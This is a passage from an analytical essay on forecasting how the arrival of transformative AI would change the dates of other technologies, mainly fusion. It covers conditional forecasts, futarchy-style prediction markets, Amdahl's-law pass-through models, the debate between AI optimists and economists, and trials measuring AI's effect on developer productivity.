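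A pause in AI development would remove some of AI's help to other fields and some of its demand for electricity, but it would also free money for those fields, so it is unclear whether it would speed them up or slow them down overall. Strict rules on all powerful technologies would cause delays everywhere. A fusion forecast that assumes an AI pause should also allow for whatever made politicians agree to one. *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, describes asking the AI model Claude Opus 5 about the risk of an AI disaster costing more than $1 billion. The model gave a 62 percent chance if the United States legislated a pause before the end of 2026, and 8 percent if it did not. Its reasoning was that Congress would act that quickly only after a shock, and that the shock, rather than the pause, could cause the damage.

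### Why the reason for the news matters

In a more realistic example, AI affects fusion and the two also share a cause. Suppose fusion by 2036 has a 21 percent chance with neither early AI nor a boom. Early AI adds 10 points and a boom adds 17.5. The chances of a boom and of early AI are the same as in the first table. The forecast for fusion is still 45 percent with early AI and 25 percent without it, but now AI causes half of the 20-point gap and the boom causes the other half.

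The table shows how the fusion forecast responds to different kinds of news.

| News | Early AI | Boom | Fusion by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 40% | 31% |
| Better algorithms | 50% | 40% | 33% |
| An investment boom | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| A benchmark was easier than thought | 30% | 40% | 31% |
| A new AI date, with no reason given | 50% | 51% | 35% |

Better algorithms make AI arrive sooner without making more money available, so the fusion forecast rises only by the direct effect of 0.20 × 10, or 2 points. News of a boom raises it by 9 points, because the money helps fusion whether or not AI arrives. The update formula from the previous section gives 4 points, which is correct only for the last row, where the forecaster doesn't know why AI is coming sooner and so becomes somewhat more confident of a boom.

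The benchmark case is different because AI has not improved. If a model passes a test years ahead of schedule and the test turns out to be easy, the chance of transformative AI should stay where it was. It should even fall if the forecaster had taken earlier scores on that test as a sign of progress. A forecaster who has defined advanced AI as "passes this test" will be misled, because the chance of passing by 2031 may have risen from 30 to 50 percent. But the extra 20 points consist of futures in which AI passes the test and still can't do the research. In those futures the chance of fusion is only 25 percent, so *a* falls from 45 to 37 percent and the fusion forecast stays at 31 percent.

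Real news rarely fits neatly into one category. CNA's *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* reports Goldman Sachs' forecast that annual AI spending will reach $1.4 trillion by the end of 2027. This is news of a boom in AI, and fusion benefits only if some of the money or the demand for power spreads to it. The November revision by Lifland and colleagues counts as news of better algorithms if AI tools caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic, but it is closer to news of a boom if extra computing power did, as Tadepalli suspects.

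Better algorithms can at first hurt the prospects of a power technology. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released AI models that had apparently cost far less to train than American ones. Utility Dive reported that shares in Oklo and NuScale, which develop new nuclear fission reactors, fell more than 20 percent in a day as investors worried that AI would need less electricity. Analysts at J.P. Morgan countered that cheaper AI could spread faster, and that a large enough increase in use would raise electricity demand. The 2 points in the table for better algorithms could be too high or too low, depending on who was right.

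### What success in medicine says about fusion

Nobody knows how much transformative AI would speed up research across fields, and this uncertainty links forecasts for technologies that have nothing else in common. Suppose AI has arrived early and is equally likely to speed up research a lot or a little. If the speedup is large, fusion has a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2036, and a certain cancer treatment has a 70 percent chance of approval by 2034. If it is small, the chances are 30 and 40 percent. Before any results come in, the forecast for fusion is the average of 60 and 30, or 45 percent.

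If regulators then approve the treatment on time, Bayes' rule raises the chance that AI is powerful from 50 to 64 percent (0.35/0.55), and the fusion forecast rises to 49 percent. If the treatment misses its date, the fusion forecast falls to 40 percent. The treatment itself does not advance fusion, so funding an extra cancer trial would not make a reactor arrive sooner.

The cause of the success matters here too. A treatment that chemists found without AI, or that arrived early because regulators had shortened their reviews, would give the forecaster almost no evidence about fusion. Even a success that AI clearly produced might depend on something fusion lacks, such as large collections of published data. In Epoch AI's terms, the AI's ability is common to every technology, but each technology has its own difficulty. The more of the uncertainty comes from difficulty, the less a forecaster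 can learn about one field from results in another.

### Can conditional markets measure effects?

If a market could measure AI's effect directly, a funder would not have to estimate every link. The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 1999 that markets can similarly estimate the effects of decisions. In futarchy, the form of government Hanson proposes, voters choose the goals and betting markets determine the policies. A company's board could use the same method to decide whether to fire its chief executive. One market would forecast the share price if the executive goes, and another if the executive stays. The board would choose the option with the higher forecast and refund the bets on the other.

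Dynomight objects that such markets produce only conditional probabilities. A low price in the "fired" market may mean that traders expect the share price to drop first and the board to respond by firing the executive. Asking about a firing next week and the share price in six months avoids this problem, but a third factor could still affect both. If the chair of the board hates the executive and might also wreck the company out of spite, a firing is bad news for the shares even if the executive is bad at the job. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) lists several remedies, including deciding some cases at random, but all have drawbacks.

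Letting market prices make the decision doesn't necessarily help either, as Dynomight shows with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. The organizer will flip whichever coin has the higher market price and refund all bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice for getting heads, but a trader should pay more for coin B. The trader wins if B is the heads coin, and if it turns out to be the tails coin, its price will collapse and the trader will get a refund. Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, set up this market so that coin B's type would be revealed a day before the close. Traders pushed coin B to about 90 percent, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

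Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that these prices are badly biased, and attributes the bias to new information that comes out after traders set a price but before someone makes the decision. If the decision is made when the prices are read, this bias disappears. In *Decision Selection Bias*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson adds that insiders should be free to trade, so that prices reflect what the decision-makers know, and suggests randomly rejecting 5 percent of proposals that would otherwise succeed. Hanson also thinks that serious distortions are rare. The Manifold article makes a similar argument, that real decisions seldom involve exactly known odds and a scheduled revelation.

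*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that traders can create the bias by themselves. Its example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square. If traders believe that only a prosperous country would approve the bull, they will forecast higher national welfare with it than without it, and the market will approve a waste of money. Making 5 percent of decisions by coin flip would weaken this false signal of prosperity by only 5 percent. The argument is sound if traders come to share such a belief, but there is little evidence that they do. The essay's main real-world example is a set of markets at Ford in the mid-2000s, where traders were too optimistic about new car features. Ford may have canceled some of those bets instead of settling them, which makes the prices hard to interpret.

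Dynomight's objection matters more for a link between AI and fusion than for a company's board, because Hanson's remedies are not available. Nobody chooses when AI arrives, so no insider can bring the decision-maker's knowledge to the market, and nobody can make AI come early at random in 5 percent of cases. A pair of conditional forecasts about AI and fusion will therefore always mix AI's effect with the effects of booms, wars and everything else that influences both. Forecasters who want to know what to expect if AI comes early can still use the pair, though those who know why it is coming early can do better.

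Funders can more safely treat a conditional forecast as an estimate of cause and effect when the condition is their own decision. FutureSearch, which sells such forecasts, lists four conditions under which the forecast should be close to the decision's actual effect: a specific person is deciding, that person gives the forecaster the relevant facts, the decision will come soon, and it is hard to reverse. A decision to fund AI software at a fusion laboratory can meet all four. But the evidence for FutureSearch's claim is weak, because it rests mainly on FutureSearch's own reading of the forecaster's reasoning.

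A funder who wants to speed up AI has to separate AI's effect on fusion from the correlation between them. In the example with both an effect and a boom, a government program that raised the chance of early AI from 30 to 50 percent, and changed nothing else, would raise the chance of fusion by 2036 by 2 percentage points. An official who relied on the two conditional forecasts would overestimate the gain as 4 points.

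## Estimating how much AI would shorten a project

The examples so far used an assumed figure for how much early AI would help fusion. A forecaster can estimate that figure by listing a project's remaining work and asking which parts AI could speed up.

Suppose a project needs W more years without AI, and transformative AI arrives after A years. From then on, AI makes a share f of the remaining work go s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. Work that would have taken one year then takes k years:

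k = (1 − f) + f/s

If A is less than W, the milestone arrives after T years:

T = A + (W − A)k

Suppose 20 years of work remain, and AI could do half of it ten times faster. Then k is 0.5 + 0.05, or 0.55. If AI arrives in 5 years, the remaining 15 years of work take 8.25 years, and the project finishes after 13.25 years. If AI arrives in 2 years, the remaining 18 years of work take 9.9 years, and the project finishes after 11.9 years. The project therefore finishes only 1.35 years sooner when AI arrives three years sooner.

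Writing the formula as T = Wk + A(1 − k) explains the difference. If AI arrives one year earlier, the milestone arrives 1 − k years earlier, which is 0.45 years here. This number, the pass-through, equals f(1 − 1/s) and doesn't depend on W, so a forecaster who is unsure how long the project would take without AI can still work out the shift. The pass-through never exceeds 1, so in this model a milestone cannot move by more years than AI does.

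The table gives the pass-through for different values of f and s.

| Share AI can speed up (f) | 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

When AI can speed up half the work, making that half instant rather than ten times faster adds only 0.05 to the pass-through. Raising f, the share of the work that AI can speed up, from 50 to 56 percent would add as much. Once the speed-up s exceeds f/(1 − f), the steps that AI cannot shorten take up more than half of the remaining time. This threshold is 9 when f is 90 percent and 99 when f is 99 percent, so very large speed-ups matter only for projects that AI can do almost entirely.

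Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, after a 1967 paper by Gene Amdahl. Extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run in parallel. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) gives the speedup of the whole program with N processors as 1/((1 − p) + p/N), where p is the share that can run in parallel. However many processors are added, the speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − p). For AI, the equivalent limit is 1/k, where k is the share of the project that AI can't speed up. If AI can speed up only half of a project, the whole project can go at most twice as fast.

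Published forecasts usually give T, not W, so double counting is a risk here too. If someone in the example mistakes a forecast of 13.25 years for the unaided time and then learns that AI will arrive in 2 years, the formula gives 8.2 years instead of the correct 11.9. Subtracting 1.35 years from the published forecast avoids the error.

A forecaster who is uncertain about the speed-up, s, should average the pass-throughs and not the speed-ups. Suppose s is equally likely to be 2 or 100, and f is a half. The pass-through is 0.25 in the first case and 0.50 in the second, an average of 0.37. Using the average speed-up of 51 instead gives 0.49, which is too high.

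### Which parts of a project AI can shorten

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to a hypothetical 36-month project. The project has 24 months of thinking and writing and 12 months of laboratory work, including 3 months of waiting for biological processes such as cell growth. If AI does the thinking and writing 100 times faster, the project takes 12.2 months. If robots also do the other 9 months of laboratory work 25 times faster and the waiting is unchanged, the total falls to 3.6 months. Waiting then makes up 83 percent of the project, up from 8 percent.

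They took those speed-ups from the upper range of published results and asked eight senior biomedical researchers whether they were plausible. Seven thought the figure for running experiments was too high, and all seven who answered the question about designing experiments thought that figure was too high as well. Eight people is a small sample, but they had all led projects from conception to publication. Those projects took 72 months on average, and 73 percent of that time went on tasks other than laboratory work.

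Treating that 73 percent as f would be a mistake, because many thinking tasks consist mostly of waiting. In one study that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite, peer review of a paper took 17 weeks, though reviewers spend only about six hours on each review. AI that did those six hours of reading instantly would save almost no time if the paper still sat in the same queues. If journals let AI handle the whole process, nearly all of the 17 weeks could disappear. So f depends on institutions' rules as well as on what AI can do.

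Reported speed-ups can mislead in a similar way, because many measure output. A robot that runs 16 chemical reactions at once completes far more experiments than a chemist, but no single reaction finishes sooner. In this model, s should be based on how long a team waits for the result it needs, with and without AI.

Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory expects four things to limit science once reasoning is abundant: choosing questions, access to the physical world, establishing what the evidence supports, and decisions by institutions (*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, 2026). AI can do much of the reasoning in all four, but it cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made or take responsibility for accepting a risk. To find the slow parts of a project, a forecaster should therefore split a step such as a safety review into the analysis, which AI might do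 in a day, and the tests and decisions that follow.

Fields differ greatly in how much of this slow work they involve. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that AI will most speed up the fields where researchers can best remove the bottlenecks in checking results. In pure mathematics, where computers can check proofs, f can be close to 100 percent.

### Making the model more realistic

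In the simple model, we assume that thinking and physical work are mixed evenly throughout a project, so f is the same whenever AI arrives. In real projects, people often do most of the thinking first and build afterward. The 20-year project in the table has ten years of thinking, which AI makes ten times faster, and ten years of physical work, which AI leaves unchanged. The entries are the years until the milestone.

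| Order of the work | AI in year 2 | AI in year 5 | AI in year 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly mixed | 11.9 | 13.25 | 16.4 |
| Thinking first | 12.8 | 15.5 | 20 |
| Physical work first | 11 | 11 | 12.8 |

All three projects take 11 years if AI is available from the start and 20 years without it. If the thinking comes first, getting AI in year 2 instead of year 5 saves 2.7 years, twice as much as in the even mix, but AI that arrives after year 10 doesn't help. If the physical work comes first, there is nothing for AI to speed up until year 10, so getting it in year 2 instead of year 5 saves no time. A forecaster should therefore estimate f for the work that will remain when AI arrives, not for the whole project.

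Some steps can also run at the same time. Suppose a team needs 20 years of computer modeling and 12 years of materials tests, and can do both at once. Without AI, the project takes 20 years. If AI arrives within the next 11 years, the modeling finishes before the tests, and the project takes 12 years. AI would therefore shorten the project by 8 years whether it arrived in year 2 or year 5.

Working in parallel can also help when any one of many projects could reach a milestone. Under Gustafson's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* presents as a counterpoint to Amdahl's, extra processors let people do more work in the same time. If AI made it cheap enough for ten companies to try different reactor designs instead of two, the first success might come sooner even if no company worked any faster.

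AI's help will probably also arrive in stages. Suppose that in the evenly mixed project, weaker AI makes half the work go twice as fast from year 2, and transformative AI makes it go ten times as fast from year 5. Between those dates k is 0.75, so the team does four years' work in three. It reaches the milestone after 12.7 years instead of 13.25. If transformative AI came in year 2 instead, it would now save only 0.8 years, because weaker AI was already speeding up the work.

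Robots could shorten some of the physical work. Suppose AI in year 5 speeds up half the work tenfold, as before, and robots in year 10 speed up another 30 percent fivefold. The last 20 percent never speeds up. From year 10, k is 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.20, or 0.31, and the project finishes after 11.8 years. If the robots also arrived in year 5, it would finish after 9.7 years. A forecast for the project therefore needs a separate arrival date for robots.

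AI might also find a design that makes a slow step unnecessary. In the original example with AI in year 5, the project still has 7.5 years of physical work left. A design that removed 3 of those years would bring the milestone forward by 3 years, while making AI's thinking instant would bring it forward by only 0.75. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, doubts that anyone can be confident that most bottlenecks have no workaround. That is a good reason to leave some probability for a much shorter project. But a new design may need new tests and a new license, and the forecaster has to add back the time they take.

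Finally, the project may finish before AI arrives. Then T equals W, and news about AI does not change the milestone date. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance, both before and after the news, that AI will arrive too late to affect the 20-year project. If the news moves AI's forecast arrival three years earlier in the other 75 percent of cases, the milestone moves about 1 year earlier on average, instead of 1.35 years.

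The model can also give the two conditional forecasts that the update formula needs. Suppose a project is equally likely to need 6, 10, 15, 20 or 30 years without AI. The chance of finishing within 11 years is then 40 percent, which is b. If AI arrives in year 5 and k is 0.55, the five possible times become 5.6, 7.8, 10.5, 13.3 and 18.8 years, and the chance rises to 60 percent, which is a. These estimates include only AI's effect on the work, not investment booms or other shared causes.

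### The case for a century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI will probably produce a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. In the simple model, this means k is below 0.1. Even if AI did its part instantly, it would have to speed up more than 90 percent of the work to reach that figure.

Their argument begins with the supply of researchers. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, while they estimate that AI's capacity for intellectual work grows about 25-fold a year. AI's contribution is small at first, but once it matches that of human researchers, it accounts for most of the growth in total research effort. In their conservative scenario, AI's growth then slows to fivefold a year because companies can no longer scale up training runs and AI does not speed up its own development.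 Even so, total research effort grows about ten-million-fold over a decade.

The model includes two reasons why research effort has diminishing returns. Researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so 100 times as many researchers produce only about 30 times the progress. Ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. With both effects, a century of progress in a decade requires a roughly 600-fold increase in effort. The ten-million-fold increase would produce more than 300 years of progress.

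That calculation assumes that research consists only of thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments and equipment will slow research down, so they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold. Their conservative scenario still exceeds it a thousand times over. They expect researchers to replace some experiments with simulations and learn more from existing data. If experiments became the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to designing the best ones, and companies would have strong reasons to build more laboratories.

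They also reply that overall progress is an average over fields, so mathematics and computer science could supply a century's worth even if medicine made no progress. This makes the general claim easier to defend but less useful for forecasting fusion. They expect less dramatic progress in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development. Believing in a century of progress in a decade therefore does not justify using a k of 0.1 for a particular machine.

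In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He asks how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon. He rejects both the idea that such AI would transform the world in days and the idea that it would change little.

Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can do. Processes in the outside world take time, and cells don't grow faster because a biologist is smarter. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are too few measurements to choose between the many theories. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. People impose constraints through laws, habits and ethics. Some physical laws cannot be broken. Several of these limits may loosen with time, for instance if AI develops cell experiments that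 replace animal experiments. In the simple model, f would then rise.

Even with these limits, Amodei expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biology into 5 to 10. A few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive most progress in biology, and the same small group of people often makes them. Many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about the bacterial defense system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes. Amodei infers that a shortage of talent, rather than the length of experiments, has delayed such discoveries. This evidence is selective, because people remember the discoveries that look obvious afterward, and it covers finding tools but not testing the treatments that come from them.

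Amodei is very skeptical that AI could produce 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten. These views are consistent because many discoveries can be made in parallel, but each needs several rounds of experiments that can't be rushed. Those rounds set a minimum time for any single milestone, and progress on other problems does not shorten it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe an industrial explosion that could ease the physical limits. Today, a company that adds machines eventually runs short of workers. If AI could control robots as skilled as people, factories could build robots that build more factories, and they would keep growing until natural resources ran short. They think industrial output could double every few years, or even every few months. They cite solar panels, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976,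 as a precedent for falling costs.

An industrial explosion would start later than the speed-up in thinking, because people would have to build the first robots, and new power plants and high-tech factories now take about one to three years to build. It would help some milestones far more than others. Twice as many factories can build twice as many reactors, but the first reactor still has to go through its tests in order. An industrial explosion therefore matters much more to a forecast of fusion's share of world electricity than to a forecast of when the first plant will open.

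### The case for a slower pace

Economists who expect smaller effects extend Amdahl's point to the whole economy. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. The computer does the arithmetic, but a person still has to decide which calculations are worth doing. Jones calls such tasks weak links. Growth may speed up, but the large gains come only after AI has taken over the vast majority of them. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) gives this as a strong reason to expect only modest growth in the medium term.

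*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives a formula for how much output would rise if machines performed a share q of the economy, measured by cost, with unlimited productivity. Output would rise to (1/(1 − q))^(σ/(1 − σ)) times its old level, where σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is one half, the formula reduces to 1/(1 − q), which is Amdahl's ceiling.

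If thinking tasks make up a third of the economy, unlimited productivity in those tasks would raise output by less than 20 percent when σ is 0.3, their preferred value, and by 50 percent when σ is 0.5. Output would more than triple at 0.75 and become infinite at 1.

Their simulations vary just as much. If machines keep improving as they have in American business since 1950, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent above its current trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. These figures come from a preliminary draft.

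A forecaster should not use any of these growth rates to estimate how much AI would speed up fusion. Jones and Tonetti's list of tasks that people may go on doing for decades includes running a kindergarten, caring for a patient with dementia and rewiring an old building. The first two hold back measured output, but they do not delay a reactor. The economy could therefore grow slowly while some technologies arrive quickly.

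*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) is more useful to a forecaster because it applies the same reasoning to research. Equipment and other non-labor costs make up about a third of research spending. If everything in that third became infinitely productive, research would go 2.25 times faster. Amdahl's law would give only 1.5, because it doesn't include the effect of spending the money saved on the remaining tasks, which speeds them up by another factor of 1.5. A laboratory can get this extra speedup by hiring more people, but more money doesn't help when a team is waiting for concrete to set.

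In this model, research cannot go ten times faster unless AI takes over about half of what human researchers do, however capable the AI is. If it takes over 60 percent, it must also make machines about 100 times as productive as they are now. If it takes over 80 percent, it must make them about 10 times as productive. Benjamin Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them, and the first table in this section shows the same.

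### What the disagreement depends on

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to weak links, and the mathematics supports this. To allow for experiments, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a formula in which thinking accounts for 70 percent of research and physical inputs for 30 percent. In that formula, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. Reaching ten times the current pace with no extra equipment takes only 3.7 times as much additional thinking as it would if equipment did not matter.

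Under Amdahl's law, with the same 70 and 30 percent split, research could never go more than 3.3 times faster, even with unlimited thinking. If the freed money could speed up the physical work, as in Benjamin Jones's model, the limit would be about 11 times. A century of progress in a decade requires a tenfold speedup, so it would be barely possible, and only if money can buy faster experiments.

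The estimate also depends on how much extra researchers speed up progress. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a model in which each doubling of research effort adds the same amount to the pace of progress. Under this model, ten million times more effort makes progress only about 13 times faster, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clear.

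Past evidence favors strong bottlenecks. Benjamin Jones cites estimates across hundreds of scientific and technical fields in which the typical field behaves much as Amdahl's law predicts. Those estimates come from differences between the people on a team, so they are only indirect evidence about machines. Jones also observes that a computer can do in a minute a regression that would take a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. But computers took over a narrow set of tasks, whereas transformative AI would by definition take over most intellectual tasks. In Jones's model, if superintelligent machines did 90 percent of what human researchers do now, research could go up to 225 times faster.

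Both sides expect very fast progress if AI and robots can do nearly everything, but they differ on how soon that will happen. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects economic growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, largely because automation would come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow. For fusion or a cancer drug, a forecaster can partly avoid this dispute by looking at the steps that remain, because it is much easier to find out whether a particular test takes two years than to find the value of σ for the world economy.

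### Estimating a date for one technology

Epoch AI recommends this kind of detailed work and proposes a procedure. The forecaster defines a specific technology, fixes some assumptions about AI, and estimates how long that AI would take to develop the technology or what resources it would need. The assumptions might be that AI can do any job a remote worker can, that each AI worker needs one high-end chip, and that certain robots are available to the AI. The forecaster can then vary the assumptions to see which ones affect the estimate. In the simple model, the assumptions about AI determine s, and a schedule of the remaining steps determines W and f.

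According to Epoch AI, most people who study AI's effects on technology focus on economic growth, which may not help much in predicting when a specific technology will arrive. Others cite how fast living things multiply. Fruit fly populations, for example, can double in days, which shows that fast doubling is physically possible, but not that factories could double as quickly. The closest precedent is exploratory engineering, which works out in detail how people might build a future machine, but it seldom includes explicit assumptions about AI.

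Critics also say that the future is too uncertain for such work. Epoch AI answers with two successes. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuel rockets could reach the speeds needed for spaceflight, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years in advance. Epoch AI admits that it chose these cases to make its point and that a full list of attempts might look worse. The cases are also better evidence that people can foresee what is possible than that they can foresee when it will happen. Tsiolkovsky's equation was right, but no one could have used it to predict that the first spaceflight would come in the 1940s.

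Because an intelligence far beyond our own is hard to model, Epoch AI suggests starting with something easier to imagine, such as a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If they could build a technology within a few years, smarter AIs could too. If they probably could not, the forecaster can identify which step would stop them and ask whether greater intelligence would help with it. Greater intelligence may not help with a step that consists of waiting.

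The procedure will usually produce a range. Suppose that, based on a project's schedule, AI could speed up 30 to 70 percent of the remaining work by a factor of 3 to 30. The pass-through then lies between 0.20 and 0.68, so AI that arrives three years earlier brings the milestone forward by about seven months to two years.

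## Evidence from trials and surveys of research work

In the last example, the range of 3 to 30 for the speed-up factor s was a guess. Researchers have tried to measure s for existing AI, mostly in software and office work. Their results vary from a slowdown of about a fifth to a 13-fold speed-up, largely because the studies measured different things.

### Trials with software developers

The best-known trial used models from early 2025, so its main result is out of date. In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. If the developers had chosen for themselves, they would have used AI on the tasks that suit it best, and the comparison would have overstated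 its benefit.

The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent longer). The developers had expected beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they believed the reduction had been 20 percent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of nearly 40 percent.

A 19 percent slowdown means that s was about 0.84, but only on average. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found a slowdown of either 19 or 24 percent, depending on how one averages the tasks. The data are also consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3 to 82 percent of the tasks. The range is wide because each developer did each task only once, with or without AI, so nobody knows how long the same task would have taken the other way. AI could have saved a lot of time on some tasks and wasted more on others.

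In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) found that the ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, an s of about 1.2, and that the 47 new developers took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9 percent slowdown.

METR considers these results unreliable because by then many developers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Holding back tasks can make the measured saving much too low. Suppose AI saves 10 percent of the time on half of all tasks and 50 percent on the other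 half, and that all tasks take equally long without AI. The true saving is 30 percent, but if developers hold back every task in the second half, the measured saving will be only 10 percent.

Some developers also ran several AI agents at once and struggled to say how long any one task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low and that AI was helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

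Stronger models have made such trials harder to run, because fewer people will agree to work without AI. METR's staff also find it harder to test models directly, judging by the title of a November report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

One way around the problem is to let everyone use AI and randomize which model they get. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot was small, covered only one task, and doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

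A comparison between AI models may still be what a fusion forecaster needs. If engineers at a fusion company already use AI, a baseline forecast based on their current pace includes the benefit of that use, so only the gain from better models should change the forecast date.

### The cost of checking

Faster work is worth less if it contains more mistakes. Lijo cites an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants an AI model. On tasks that the model handled well, the consultants were 25 percent faster. On a task chosen to be slightly too hard for it, they were also faster, but 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. A study that measured only time would count both results as gains. A scientist who plans the next experiment around a wrong answer could lose far more time than the AI saved.

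GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, shows the effect of checking most clearly. OpenAI announced that leading models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. But the GDPval paper estimates that GPT-5, a 2025 model, speeds up the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times if an expert reviews every answer and redoes the bad ones. Amdahl's law applies here to a single task. Better models will leave less to redo, but Lijo calculates that the review alone would limit the speed-up to 3.6 times even if every answer were right.

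Checking time falls slowly as models improve. Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error, and an error that slips through takes ten hours to fix. In Lijo's model, checking is then worthwhile as long as more than about 0.85 percent of the AI's drafts contain an error. While the error rate is above that threshold, making the AI ten times more reliable saves only about 12 minutes of checking per draft. To be reasonably sure that the error rate is below the threshold, the reviewer would have to check 352 drafts in a row and find no errors.

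The threshold falls as errors do more damage. A mistake in the design of a reactor magnet could set a project back by years, so engineers would have reason to keep checking AI's work long after programmers had stopped. They could save time by checking faster, for example with automatic tests.

AI may save time for one person while adding checking work for another. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data that Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Individual developers kept their gains, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than those gains. A study that timed only the people writing the code would miss most of these increases.

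### What scientists report

Surveys cover far more kinds of research than the trials do. In OpenAI's survey of 251 scientists, for example, participants said ChatGPT let them complete research tasks nearly twice as fast, according to UA.News' *Over two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT for ideas*. They thought that without it programming would take almost three times as long, and coming up with ideas twice as long. About 45 percent said they had to spend time checking or correcting its answers. Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026) notes that participants had chosen to join OpenAI's program, so they were probably keener on AI than most scientists. About half also thought AI could bring some discoveries forward by three to six years. Forecasters would want such an estimate, but this one is a guess about the future rather than a report of the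 scientists' experience.

Even when AI generates ideas faster, they still have to be tested. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and research funders. Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), adds that testing ideas by experiment is still slow and expensive.

If a laboratory already has more ideas than it can test, thinking of new ones faster won't by itself produce a result sooner. But a longer list can help if AI also improves the choice of what to test first. DeBardeleben describes making this choice as a problem for AI systems themselves, which have to weigh an idea's plausibility and cost against how much a result would reduce uncertainty.

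Scientists can reliably report how often they use AI and what they use it for, and they probably know whether their list of untested ideas is getting longer. But they can't observe how long the same work would have taken without AI. Even just after finishing their tasks, the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

Even an accurate answer about speed can exaggerate the benefit, because AI changes what people choose to do. Suppose a physicist asks AI for twenty extra charts, and it makes them in ten minutes instead of the three days they would have taken to program by hand. Without AI, the physicist would have made two charts and moved on, so the project is no closer to being finished, even though AI appears to have saved three days.

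This probably explains part of the gap that METR (2026) found in a survey of technical workers in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but said their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR's own staff, who presumably knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest answers.

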